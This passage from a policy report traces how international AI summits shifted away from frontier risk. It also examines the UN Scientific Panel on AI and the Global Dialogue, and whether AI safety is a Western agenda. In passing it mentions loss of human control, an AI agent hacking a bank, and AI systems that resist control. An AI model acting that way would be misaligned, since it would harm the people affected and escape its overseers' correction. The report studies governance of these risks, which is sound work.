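| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | 10 (leaders), 27 (ministers) | 1 (leaders), 10 (ministers) | Builds on Bletchley, with a separate statement on safety science |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | 58 | 16 | A note of earlier voluntary commitments |
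| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | 90 | 41 | None |

These counts leave out organisations such as the EU. The Group of 77 column also leaves out China, which signed every declaration except those from Seoul.

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Britain convened the first summit to find next steps for "the safe development of frontier AI", according to the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (UK government, 2023). Ministers told the UK Parliament that they had gathered views from hundreds of British stakeholders beforehand.

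All 28 countries at the summit, including the United States, China, India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). New Zealand joined a year later. The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of human control. They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They called it "especially urgent" to understand these risks better, and said the companies developing frontier models had a particularly strong responsibility for safety.

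Much of the declaration dealt with issues other than frontier risk. It covered AI in housing, employment, health and justice, and listed bias, privacy and fairness among the problems governments needed to address. The signatories also welcomed policies to help developing countries build their own AI capacity. But they limited their joint agenda to developing a shared scientific understanding of frontier risk and national policies to deal with it. They expected to continue this work at "future international AI Safety Summits", a name that no later summit in the series has used.

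A smaller group met on the second day to discuss testing models before release. *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023) lists ten countries, the EU, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Singapore was the only Group of 77 country present. India, Brazil, China and the three African signatories were not on the list, although they had all signed the main declaration.

In May 2024 the same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' text at Seoul, the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). Its annex was the statement of intent that led to the Network. So the group that began the institutes' joint work had largely formed by the second day of the first summit.

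Seoul also had a wider meeting for ministers. The Australian government reported in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) that 27 countries and the EU supported the ministers' statement. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published their names in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Mexico and New Zealand were new, and China, Brazil and Ireland were missing. The list doesn't show whether those three declined to sign or had no minister there.

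The titles of both Seoul summit documents include innovation and inclusion alongside safety. The agenda had therefore started to widen by May 2024, when Rishi Sunak was still British prime minister and Joe Biden was still US president.

### Paris and New Delhi

France hosted the third summit and co-chaired it with India. More than 100 countries sent participants. The six priorities in the closing statement were access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation, work, sustainability and international cooperation (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The practical results included a platform for public-interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use, and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

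Safety still appeared in the text, but mostly in lists of adjectives such as "ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". In the one paragraph on safety, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the resulting voluntary commitments. The only risk they promised to keep working on was to information integrity. They did not mention frontier models, biological weapons or loss of control.

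The Canadian copy lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. Climate Action, an environmental events organisation, counted 61 countries, perhaps because some joined late. The United States and Britain did not sign.

India hosted the fourth summit alone. In the New Delhi Declaration, 90 countries, the EU and the UN's agricultural development fund agreed on seven themes, or *chakras*: skills, social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). Some of these themes came from the Paris summit, which had covered energy, work and the digital divide. India gave more weight to affordable access to the resources needed to build and use AI, and to helping countries adopt applications that had worked elsewhere. The declaration backs these aims with a charter for the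 "democratic diffusion" of AI and a shared collection of successful uses.

Trustworthy AI remained one of the seven themes, and India ran a working group on "safe and trusted AI", but the declaration changed the heading to "Secure and Trusted AI". The main result under that heading is the Trusted AI Commons, a platform where anyone can find testing tools, benchmarks and good practices and adapt them to local conditions. It could help a government that is just beginning to test AI systems, and none of the earlier declarations had offered such a platform. The platform includes no commitments from the companies that build frontier models.

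Neither "safety" nor "risk" appears anywhere in the declaration. At Bletchley, governments had called for urgent work to understand dangerous capabilities. In New Delhi they wrote that a better understanding of "potential security aspects" remained important, and they endorsed "industry-led voluntary measures". (The word "voluntary" occurs ten times.)

Officials had settled the declaration's section on security before the summit. On 10 February the Council of the EU sent its members a revised draft, the *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), with the same section on security as the final text. So nobody removed a stronger passage in the last days of negotiation, though an earlier draft may have had one.

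### Frontier risk returns outside the series

France returned to the subject of safety on 9 November 2026, when Emmanuel Macron announced the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) after a meeting held in Paris and online. *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (Open Magazine, 2026) reported around 50 participants, including heads of government, laboratory leaders and researchers. Macron said they backed independent public assessments of advanced models, faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers.

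*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral were among the companies that signed the call, and that the signatories promised mechanisms for shutting models down. It also reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text lacked teeth. *International security of the AI* (2026), from the Lebanese site Libnanews, reports that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, and that assessments should cover malicious use and loss of control, which the Paris statement of 2025 had left out.

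Two weeks later Barbados hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, also outside the main series, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres. According to the Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*, Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a common framework for AI risks, with independent testing of advanced models and cross-border reporting of serious incidents. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said a laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a bank in her country. She also wanted buyers to have the right to switch off the systems they had bought.

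The hosts' closing statement was only an appeal, and it isn't clear which governments will support it. The Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of a promise from Washington or Beijing.

### Why the agenda moved

The Paris summit most needs explaining, because frontier risk lost its central place on the agenda there, before India hosted a summit alone. People have attributed the change to pressure from developing countries, rich countries' desire for investment, and new US and UK policies.

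The timing suggests that Washington and London did not cause the change. Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, three weeks before the summit. In their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Singh and Verdier, the Indian and French officials who chaired the preparatory group on governance, said that the group had already met for seven months, so it began no later than the summer of 2024, while Biden was president. The group included 29 states, international organisations, companies and civil society groups, and it took what they called "a broad lens", with safety frameworks as one subject among many. By 7 February, less than three weeks after Trump took office, the Council of the EU was circulating the final *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), with only a small change to its title. It is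 hard to believe that the new administration rewrote a long text in that time and then refused to sign it.

The American and British change of course probably mattered more afterwards. These governments had done most to put frontier risk on the agenda, but both later took "safety" out of the names of their own institutes, and in New Delhi they signed a declaration that does not mention it. The declaration also omits parts of the Paris statement, including human rights, gender equality and support for the UN's plans for AI governance. India may have left these out to get an American signature, but there is no public record of who asked for which change. The change of course is less clear in Britain's case than in the United States', since Britain took part in Macron's meeting in 2026. According to Libnanews, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute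 there and planned to put AI near the top of the country's G20 agenda in 2027.

Developing countries did press for access, and India was well placed to help them in Paris, since one of its officials co-chaired the governance group. Guterres supported the demand too, complaining in a speech published by the United Nations that most developing nations were "left out in the cold" while a few companies and countries raced ahead. This pressure explains what governments added to the agenda but not what they removed, because the Bletchley Declaration had covered both development and catastrophic risk, and 11 members of the Group of 77 had signed it. Bridgetown is further evidence that a government in the Global South need not choose between the two. But Barbados is one small country and co-hosted with the UN, so the meeting is weak evidence of what India or Brazil wanted from Paris.

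The evidence on investment is mostly indirect. One of the six priorities in Paris was innovation "driving industrial recovery and development", a natural aim for a government that wants its own AI industry. But rich countries were not alone in this aim. Fortune (2026) credited the New Delhi summit with a $200 billion boost and called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". Even when France returned to safety, it made an economic case for doing so. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), as the Dutch government titled the text it published, the participants in Macron's meeting said they wanted to lay the foundations for "safe adoption".

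On balance, France and India changed the agenda while preparing for the Paris summit, after Seoul had opened it to more subjects. Development and investment both gave them reasons to do so. The change in Washington came too late to cause this, but it left the summits without their most powerful supporter of work on frontier risk as India prepared to host.

### Did more countries sign because the text asked for less?

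The declarations became less demanding. None was binding, but at Bletchley governments resolved to develop testing tools, build public-sector expertise and keep working together on risks from frontier AI. In New Delhi they mostly took note of voluntary initiatives.

Every country at Bletchley signed, but Britain had invited few. In Paris, more than 100 countries took part and around 60 signed. Most of the 90 countries on the New Delhi list never had a chance to sign a declaration on catastrophic risk, so nobody knows whether countries such as Peru or Bangladesh would have refused a stronger text.

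Countries that could sign at more than one summit are more informative, but they don't follow a simple pattern. The United States and Britain refused the Paris statement but signed in New Delhi. A weaker text could explain the change, but the Paris statement had asked very little of them on frontier risk, so they are more likely to have objected to something else in it. Seven countries that signed in Paris are absent from the New Delhi list, including South Africa, Thailand and Uruguay. Nigeria is also absent, although it had signed at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. If an undemanding text were enough to attract signatures, these countries should have signed in New Delhi, especially with India as host.

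A late signature is also possible. Fortune reported that 88 countries and organisations had adopted the declaration when it came out, a day later than expected, while the ministry's list has 92.

### Diluted, or more representative?

Those who think the summits diluted safety have strong evidence in the wording of the summit statements. They can also argue that governments missed opportunities. A summit is one of the few occasions when heads of government and the leaders of AI companies are in the same place, and at Seoul the companies promised frameworks for managing severe risks. The signatories in Paris noted those promises, but in New Delhi governments neither repeated them nor asked whether the companies had kept them.

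Much of the practical work continued after the agenda changed, including the Safety Report and the Network, and the EU used the companies' promises in its Code of Practice. But far fewer countries run that work than sign the declarations.

Defenders of the new agenda can reply that the early summits represented a minority of countries and their concerns. The lists of signatories support this argument for New Delhi, where Group of 77 members made up 46% of the countries that signed, compared with 39% at Bletchley. The number of Latin American and Caribbean signatories rose from two to 13, and the number of African signatories from three to 12, although most African states still did not sign. But in Paris, where the agenda changed most, the Group of 77's share was only 28%, because so many of the new signatories were European.

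It is less clear that the content became more representative. Developing countries have asked for better access to computing power and skills, and the New Delhi Declaration puts this first. But it doesn't mention bias, fraud, failures in local languages or the market power of a few companies, the deployment risks that critics said the early summits neglected. Bletchley had covered bias, and Paris had covered linguistic diversity and market concentration. A Kenyan official who thought Bletchley paid too much attention to biological weapons would find in New Delhi a better account of AI's potential benefits for Kenya, but less about its risks there.

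Some people who wanted a different kind of governance were also disappointed. Fortune wrote that many had hoped for a way for middle powers to shape AI, so that the benefits would not all go to American and Chinese companies. Some left with "mixed feelings". Mottley's demands in Bridgetown for independent tests and a right to switch systems off are closer to what both camps say they want, because they would protect small countries from both model risks and deployment risks. Whether she succeeds depends on the AI companies and the governments that regulate them.

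Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications gives its theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and its two priorities as prosperity for all and the safe use of AI. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider promised to build on all four earlier summits and to help communities with fewer resources find their way among the many bodies that deal with AI. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (Swissinfo, 2026).

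Swiss politicians are already arguing about the agenda for the 2027 summit in Geneva. Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen* reports that members of all six groups in the National Council, the lower house of parliament, want it to centre on global risks. Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, wants to keep regulation to a minimum and present Switzerland as a place for research and innovation. The government also plans to invite mainly ministers rather than heads of state, which may make it harder to reach agreements that need a leader's authority.

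In November 2026 the Swiss government opposed a motion for international rules on severe AI risks, despite sharing some of the concern behind it, Inside IT reported in *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). It was willing to accept other motions calling for Switzerland to work in Geneva for minimum standards on the extreme risks of the most capable models, and for an international network to evaluate those models independently. It gave no reasons for accepting them, according to cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*, and the National Council still has to vote.

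## What did the United Nations set up, and who objected?

The United Nations now has a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting where governments can discuss the panel's findings. Every member state can attend the meeting, and the General Assembly, where each state has one vote, appoints the panel's members. Governments created both by consensus in August 2025, but the United States objected six months later, when the Assembly was filling the panel's seats.

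### From advisory body to resolution

The idea came from the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group of experts that began advising UN Secretary-General António Guterres in 2023. The group's final report in 2024 proposed both a scientific panel and a global dialogue, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the UN Panel. In September 2024 governments agreed to create both in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. Spain and Costa Rica then led months of negotiations over how the two bodies would work, according to Mishra and Manger (2025) in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*. The General Assembly adopted the result as resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025.

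The UN General Assembly's resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), calls for the UN Panel to produce one summary report a year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The members review existing research instead of doing their own, and they may add shorter briefs on particular themes. Both the Panel and the Global Dialogue are limited to non-military AI.

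The Panel also may not tell governments what to do. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel and chairs the Safety Report, defended this rule at the United Nations briefing that launched the Panel's first report in July 2026. He said that evidence gets distorted when people mix it with political preferences, and gave the wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example. His co-chair, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, said the rule made the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

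The rule also prevents the Panel from answering some questions that governments most need answered. A reporter asked why the report did not recommend an international body to check new models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations weren't the Panel's role, although the members were well aware of the issue.

### Forty members from 2,600 candidates

An open call in the autumn of 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The United Nations reported that its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO reviewed them. Guterres then recommended 40 people. He had to consider expertise, discipline, geography and gender, and to give "due consideration" to government nominees. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation. The Assembly appointed all 40 candidates, 19 women and 21 men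 from 37 countries, for terms that end on 11 February 2029.

The table's counts come from the short profiles in the United Nations' *Panel Members*. It uses the Group of 77's membership list to define the Global South and shows China separately. For members with jobs in two places, it counts the job that seems to be the main one.

| Country or region | Members by nationality | Members by place of work |
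|---|---|---|
| Group of 77 countries | 17 | 9 |
| China | 2 | 1 |
| United States and Canada | 3 | 9 |
| Europe, including Russia | 12 | 11 |
| Australia, Israel, Japan, Mexico, South Korea and Türkiye | 6 | 5 |
| Profile gives no clear place of work | – | 5 |

Of the 17 members from Group of 77 countries, nine work in a Group of 77 country. Six work at universities in North America or Europe, including Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal at Princeton and Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt at ETH Zurich. It is unclear from their profiles where the other two, Awa Bousso Dramé of Cabo Verde and Bilal Mateen of Pakistan, work.

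The difference is greatest for Africa. Eight members are African, but only three clearly have their main job there: Vukosi Marivate in South Africa, Joyce Nakatumba Nabende in Uganda and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, an Ethiopian who runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. Counting by workplace can understate someone's ties to home, though. Tegawendé Bissyandé, a professor in Luxembourg, also co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso.

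The limit of two members per nationality has a similar gap, since it doesn't restrict which country members work in. Only two members are American, but eight have posts at American institutions, counting Martha Palmer, who has retired from the University of Colorado, and Maria Ressa, who is also a professor at Columbia University.

Even when members are counted by where they work, the Panel is much more international than the Safety Report's writing team. At least 15 of its 40 members work outside Europe and North America, compared with one of the 33 writers of the Safety Report's 2026 edition. These members also write the Panel's report, whereas most of the Safety Report's contributors from the Global South could only advise or comment. Bengio has worked on both projects, as have Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Balaraman Ravindran of India, who sit on the Panel and advised on the Safety Report.

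In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Tony Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large US technology firms. The profiles suggest he means Tadesse, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese, chief scientist of Salesforce. Other members have commercial ties elsewhere. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian state-owned bank, and Román Orús co-founded Multiverse Computing.

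### The vote of 12 February 2026

The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States, which had asked for the vote, and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states didn't vote, and the UN's account of the meeting doesn't include their reasons.

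The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and to stay out of technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Desmarais also quotes her as saying that AI governance "is not a matter for the UN to dictate" (*UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*).

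This objection doesn't fit the Panel very well, since the Panel can't make or even recommend rules. It has more force against the Dialogue. The Dialogue can't regulate anything either, but the co-chairs of its second session must hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. These could shape later rules, as the companies' promises at Seoul helped shape the EU's code. If American officials don't want rules to develop this way at the UN, they have good reason to object early.

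It is harder to explain why they didn't object in August 2025, when the Assembly created both bodies. Donald Trump was already president, and no country asked for a vote.

Ukraine supported the Panel and objected only to Neznamov. Its representative said that Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions, including the bank, that could create a conflict of interest. But the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject one member without opposing the other 39. The UN's account contains no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia, so saying that Paraguay shared Washington's view of the UN's mandate would be a guess.

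Speaking for the Group of 77 and China, Uruguay's representative regretted that anyone had called a vote and repeated the bloc's demand for international frameworks that "guarantee the fair inclusion of developing countries" in AI governance. Support within the bloc was broad but not unanimous, since two members, Paraguay and Tunisia, withheld theirs.

Several supporters also said what they expected of the Panel. China wanted it to treat capacity-building (helping countries acquire the skills, computing power and institutions to use AI) as a "core issue". Britain asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

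### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026, just before the ITU's annual AI for Good summit in the same city. Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, co-chaired it. Okonji (2026), in *UN, ITU Plan Global Dialogue to Address AI-influenced Social, Economic Realities*, reports that the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office provided a joint secretariat. These three bodies had also reviewed the candidates for the Panel.

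Six months of consultations came first and drew more than 1,500 written submissions. According to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), only governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, the co-chairs counted delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 3,000 participants. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. Both counts imply that some governments stayed away, so Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) overstate attendance in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* when they write that all 193 member states sat at the same table. Still, many more governments attended than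 appear on any of the summits' lists of signatories.

The Panel had an hour to present its report on the first morning. Ministers and other officials then spoke, followed by companies, researchers and civil society groups. The rest of the programme covered four themes: the opportunities and effects of AI, the gaps between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and human oversight. The timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* has the sessions on the first two themes at the same time, so a government that could afford to send only one official had to choose between them.

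The United States took part despite its vote in February, but only at working level. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke about adoption and economic growth. Guterres proposed a pledge on child safety and called for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030. He also raised autonomous weapons, even though the Dialogue's mandate excludes them. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) quotes him saying that AI "does not respect that line" between civilian and military use.

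The formal outcome was a non-binding summary by the two co-chairs, which governments did not have to approve. The co-chairs saw four areas of "emerging convergence", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. One was that AI holds promise for development if countries build real capacity rather than just getting access to finished products. Another was that differences in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop and govern AI.

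Three international lawyers who read the delegations' statements found less agreement. The co-chairs had listed human rights among the meeting's recurring themes. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), the lawyers note that the EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law, but the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China didn't mention human rights. Both accounts can be right, since a theme can recur without everyone taking it up, but the statements are better evidence of what governments would sign. The lawyers thought universal access to AI was the only common theme that might lead to commitments.

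Two weeks after the meeting, people who spoke about it with Tanner and colleagues were mildly positive. More than one saw it as the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion too abstract.

The second session will be in New York in May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology for development. It should have more to work with, since the Panel's first report was only preliminary and the United Nations expects the first comprehensive one in 2027. Before then, the Panel planned briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of existing AI governance. The talks on common understandings will then feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. A UN fund for AI is also under discussion, but Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said in Geneva that it was too early to discuss amounts.

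### Doubts about the Panel

Governments tried to protect the Panel from pressure by states, companies and the UN's own agencies. They were most successful against pressure from states, since no government reviews or approves the Panel's text. Rich and developing countries had disputed this point during the negotiations.

The safeguards against company influence are weaker. Candidates had to disclose their conflicts of interest when they applied, and members must keep doing so, but the resolution doesn't require anyone to publish the disclosures. The four members from industry can't outvote the other 36, and industry researchers know things about frontier models that outsiders don't. Excluding them would also have kept out Tadesse, one of the Panel's few members who work in Africa. But readers should be able to find out whether Barral or Nickel helped write about their employers' products.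 Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, argue that the Panel's first report leaves open how its members understand, secure and demonstrate their independence. Publishing the disclosures and saying who wrote what would answer much of that criticism with few drawbacks.

Oweke writes that the UN's agencies compete for mandates and donors' money, and that governments therefore wanted them to provide only administrative and logistical help. Governments were also unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN's digital office. Yet the UN's *FAQ* says that the head of that office, Amandeep Gill, and his staff coordinate the secretariat, which also provides "substantive support" when the Panel asks for it. The UN adds that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that nobody at the UN has to approve the findings. There is no evidence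 that the secretariat has interfered, but the arrangement gives the digital office a larger role than governments intended.

#### Money and rules

The Assembly gave the Panel no new money and asked Guterres to support it "within existing resources". He complained at the July briefing that member states don't always pay their contributions in full or on time. The Panel depends on voluntary contributions from states, foundations and companies for anything more. A frontier developer could therefore help pay for a body that assesses its products, although the UN would have to disclose the payment publicly.

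Voluntary contributions are also supposed to cover travel for participants from developing countries, although the IPCC's committee on low participation had recommended steady funding for this. If donors lose interest, the Panel's members in Kampala and Recife will probably be affected before those in Princeton.

The resolution also contains few rules for the Panel's work. Oweke points out that a plenary of all member states sets the procedures of the IPCC and of IPBES, the equivalent body for biodiversity, including those for handling conflicts of interest and for preparing and approving reports. Governments couldn't agree on comparable principles for the AI panel, so they adopted a vague text without specifying how to fill the gaps. Letting the Panel's members write their own rules protects them from governments, but outsiders can't accuse them of breaking those rules unless the members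 first publish them, as Britain asked them to do.

#### A report every year

The IPCC takes six or seven years over each cycle of assessments and IPBES takes three, but the UN Panel has to report every year. Ressa said the members wrote their first report in about a month and a half, with figures that ran through May, for publication on 1 July. That left little time for outside specialists to check it for mistakes, and the resolution doesn't require such a review. Members commit to drafting and reviewing, and may consult other experts informally. Oweke adds that the thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

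A slower schedule would suit AI poorly, because an assessment that took six years would describe models that nobody uses any more. The pace is also less unusual than the comparison with climate science implies, since a full edition of the Safety Report has come out about once a year. But the Safety Report has a staff of 14 and a long list of outside reviewers who read its drafts. The UN Panel could add a similar outside review without spending much. Ressa described the Panel's first report as the minimum on which all 40 members agreed. This makes it less likely that they exaggerated, but they may have left out subjects on which they needed more time to agree.

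#### Answerable to all states

Defenders of the Panel can reply that it is the only scientific body on AI that answers to every state. The Assembly appoints the Panel's members and can question its co-chairs up to twice a year. Bengio and Ressa took questions in New York in June 2026, and Bengio said many were about the concentration of power and the gap between countries. A diplomat from Togo has no comparable chance to ask questions about the Safety Report, and Togo has no nominee on the report's advisory panel.

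The UN sometimes overstates what is new about the Panel. It contrasts the Panel with "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives", which does not fairly describe the Safety Report, now in its second edition. But the UN's claim about accountability is sound, and it addresses Buchanan and Keohane's worry about institutions that answer mainly to their richest backers.

Being answerable to all states doesn't make the Panel's findings more accurate or remove the need for published rules and proper review. The Assembly could not change individual names on the list and can't correct a sentence in a report, but it can reconsider the whole arrangement. The resolution provides for a Dialogue every year but fixes the venues only for 2026 and 2027, and it allows the Assembly to decide during the review of the Global Digital Compact whether both bodies continue. That review falls in the session that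 opens in September 2027, more than a year before the first members' terms end. Governments that dislike the Panel's reports could use the review to close the Panel or rewrite its mandate, which gives members a reason to be careful about offending them.

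## Is AI safety a Western agenda?

Critics often call international work on AI safety a Western agenda. They may mean that it ranks speculative harms above present ones, that it treats safety as a property of models and overlooks how people use them, that it holds back countries that come late to AI, or that the people it affects had no say in it. Someone can accept one of these complaints and reject the rest. Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, object that institutions in a few wealthy countries shape AI governance for everyone else. But they write from Asia, and they say policymakers there have "barely moved the needle" on discussing catastrophic risk.

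### Future harms and present ones

Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, introduced essays on AI safety from five regions of the Global Majority for the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. She argued that safety discussions had focused on speculative existential risks and played down the harm AI was already doing. Ben Kereopa-Yorke, who wrote about Oceania, was much harsher at the series' public event, where he called the safety movement a "technological theology" that chases undefined futures (Brookings, *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety*, 2025). He wanted it to address the electricity and water that data centres consume while rising seas threaten Pacific islands.

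People in rich countries make this complaint too. Sam Gregory, who runs the New York human rights group WITNESS, raised it in July 2026 at the safety session of the Global Dialogue in Geneva. *Thematic discussion 3*, the United Nations' automatic and unofficial transcript of the session, records him saying that people hear "safe" and think of catastrophe, when the most widespread harm is already here. He meant deepfakes and the doubt they create about what is real.

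Whether a harm is speculative depends on the evidence, and there is more evidence now than when Okolo and Kereopa-Yorke spoke in February 2025. The Safety Report's lead writer told the Geneva session that laboratory studies and real incidents had shown that concerns about frontier models had merit. One example was Mythos, an Anthropic model that had drawn attention to the risk of cyberattacks. The evidence is weaker for some other dangers. The lead writer described frontier risks as the area where the evidence is "sketchiest", and said this was a reason for experts to study them.

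Severe risks also cross borders, and they may do the most damage in countries with weak defences. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) puts the cost of a 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica at around 2.4% of the country's annual GDP. The attackers targeted more than 20 government agencies, and the government declared a national emergency. The attack predates ChatGPT, so it shows how vulnerable a small state can be but doesn't show how much AI adds to the danger. The paper also puts the cost of cybercrime to African countries in 2021 at 10% of GDP, or $4.12 billion, but Africa's GDP was well over $2 trillion, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

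Some future AI risks are hard to separate from present ones. Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told the Brookings event that scam centres in places like Myanmar and Cambodia already involve hundreds of thousands of people. He expects frontier models to make these operations more effective through voice cloning, automated phishing and better hacking. His proposals would help against both current and more advanced scams. He wants the designers of cybersecurity tests to use local knowledge of how criminals work, developers to make safeguards work in Southeast Asian languages, and rich countries to help the region afford defensive AI tools.

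This evidence makes it hard to dismiss frontier risks as imaginary, but it doesn't show how much attention governments should give them. Someone can believe that a model may one day help terrorists build a biological weapon and still think that a ministry with two AI specialists should have them work on benefit claims that a computer wrongly rejects. Britain's spending on testing frontier models doesn't come out of Kenya's welfare budget, but the few Kenyan officials who understand AI have limited time, and the agendas of the meetings they attend affect how they use it.

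### An African agenda for AI safety

Some of the clearest support for safety work comes from African researchers who also complain of exclusion. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., 2025) has 25 authors, most at African institutions. They say that African perspectives have had little influence on the debate. Yet they take their categories of risk (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks) from the 2025 Safety Report, which they call the gold standard in the field.

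African cases fit into the Safety Report's categories without much difficulty, although many are deployment risks. Fraudsters in Ghana use deepfakes to impersonate relatives in mobile money scams. AI-altered audio clips spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 election. African developers build medical and educational tools on models trained mostly on European and American data, then find that the models work poorly for local users.

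The paper also covers severe risks. Segun and colleagues fear that the armed groups that have attacked military bases in Nigeria and Mali could seize AI-enabled weapons, and that extremists use open-source AI for propaganda. They discuss these dangers under a heading that includes "loss of control", but their examples involve drones, mercenaries and armed groups rather than a model that escapes human oversight. So the paper is good evidence that African researchers take catastrophic misuse seriously, but weaker evidence that they share the worry about AI systems that resist control.

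They propose an African AI Safety Institute, tests in more than 25 African languages and an annual forum on AI safety and security at the African Union. They would be unlikely to ask for their own institute if they considered safety a foreign concern. Okolo also lists groups in the Global South that already work on AI safety, including the ILINA Program and AI Safety Cape Town in Africa, impactRIO in Brazil and AI Safety Colombia. Some of these groups may have borrowed their ideas from Oxford or San Francisco, but that would be a poor reason to discount what researchers in Cape Town conclude about risks to South Africa.

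### When a safe model does harm

The most developed version of the objection is about what "safety" means. Orembo (2026), a Kenyan policy specialist at the think tank Research ICT Africa, accepts in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* that deception, biological attacks and loss of control are legitimate concerns. But she argues that international efforts mostly measure these model risks and miss the deployment risks that already threaten many Africans' livelihoods.

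Her examples include a credit-scoring system that shuts informal workers out of finance, a digital identity programme that citizens cannot realistically refuse, and a medical translation model that fails in a language nobody tested it in. A model could pass every frontier safety test and still cause these harms, because the tests don't cover the lender, government office or hospital that uses it.

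Orembo also explains why a safeguard that works in one country may fail in another. If a company publishes a report on its model's weaknesses, somebody can use the report to force a change in a country with working courts, a strong data protection authority and an active press. Without those institutions, nobody can make the company fix the problems it has disclosed. Voluntary commitments and official risk ratings have the same limitation, since they also depend on someone being able to act on them.

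Some evidence suggests that nobody is checking many of these systems. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of deployed AI systems across the Global South in ten years, while other researchers had documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. An unpublished audit by Galdon Clavell's organisation, Eticas, concluded that a system scoring 3.9 million children in a Latin American country for welfare risks in practice detected poverty. Eticas carries out such audits and has an interest in finding a shortage of them, but even if the count missed half of the published ones, the total would be fewer than 40.

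#### Should safety institutes check deployed systems?

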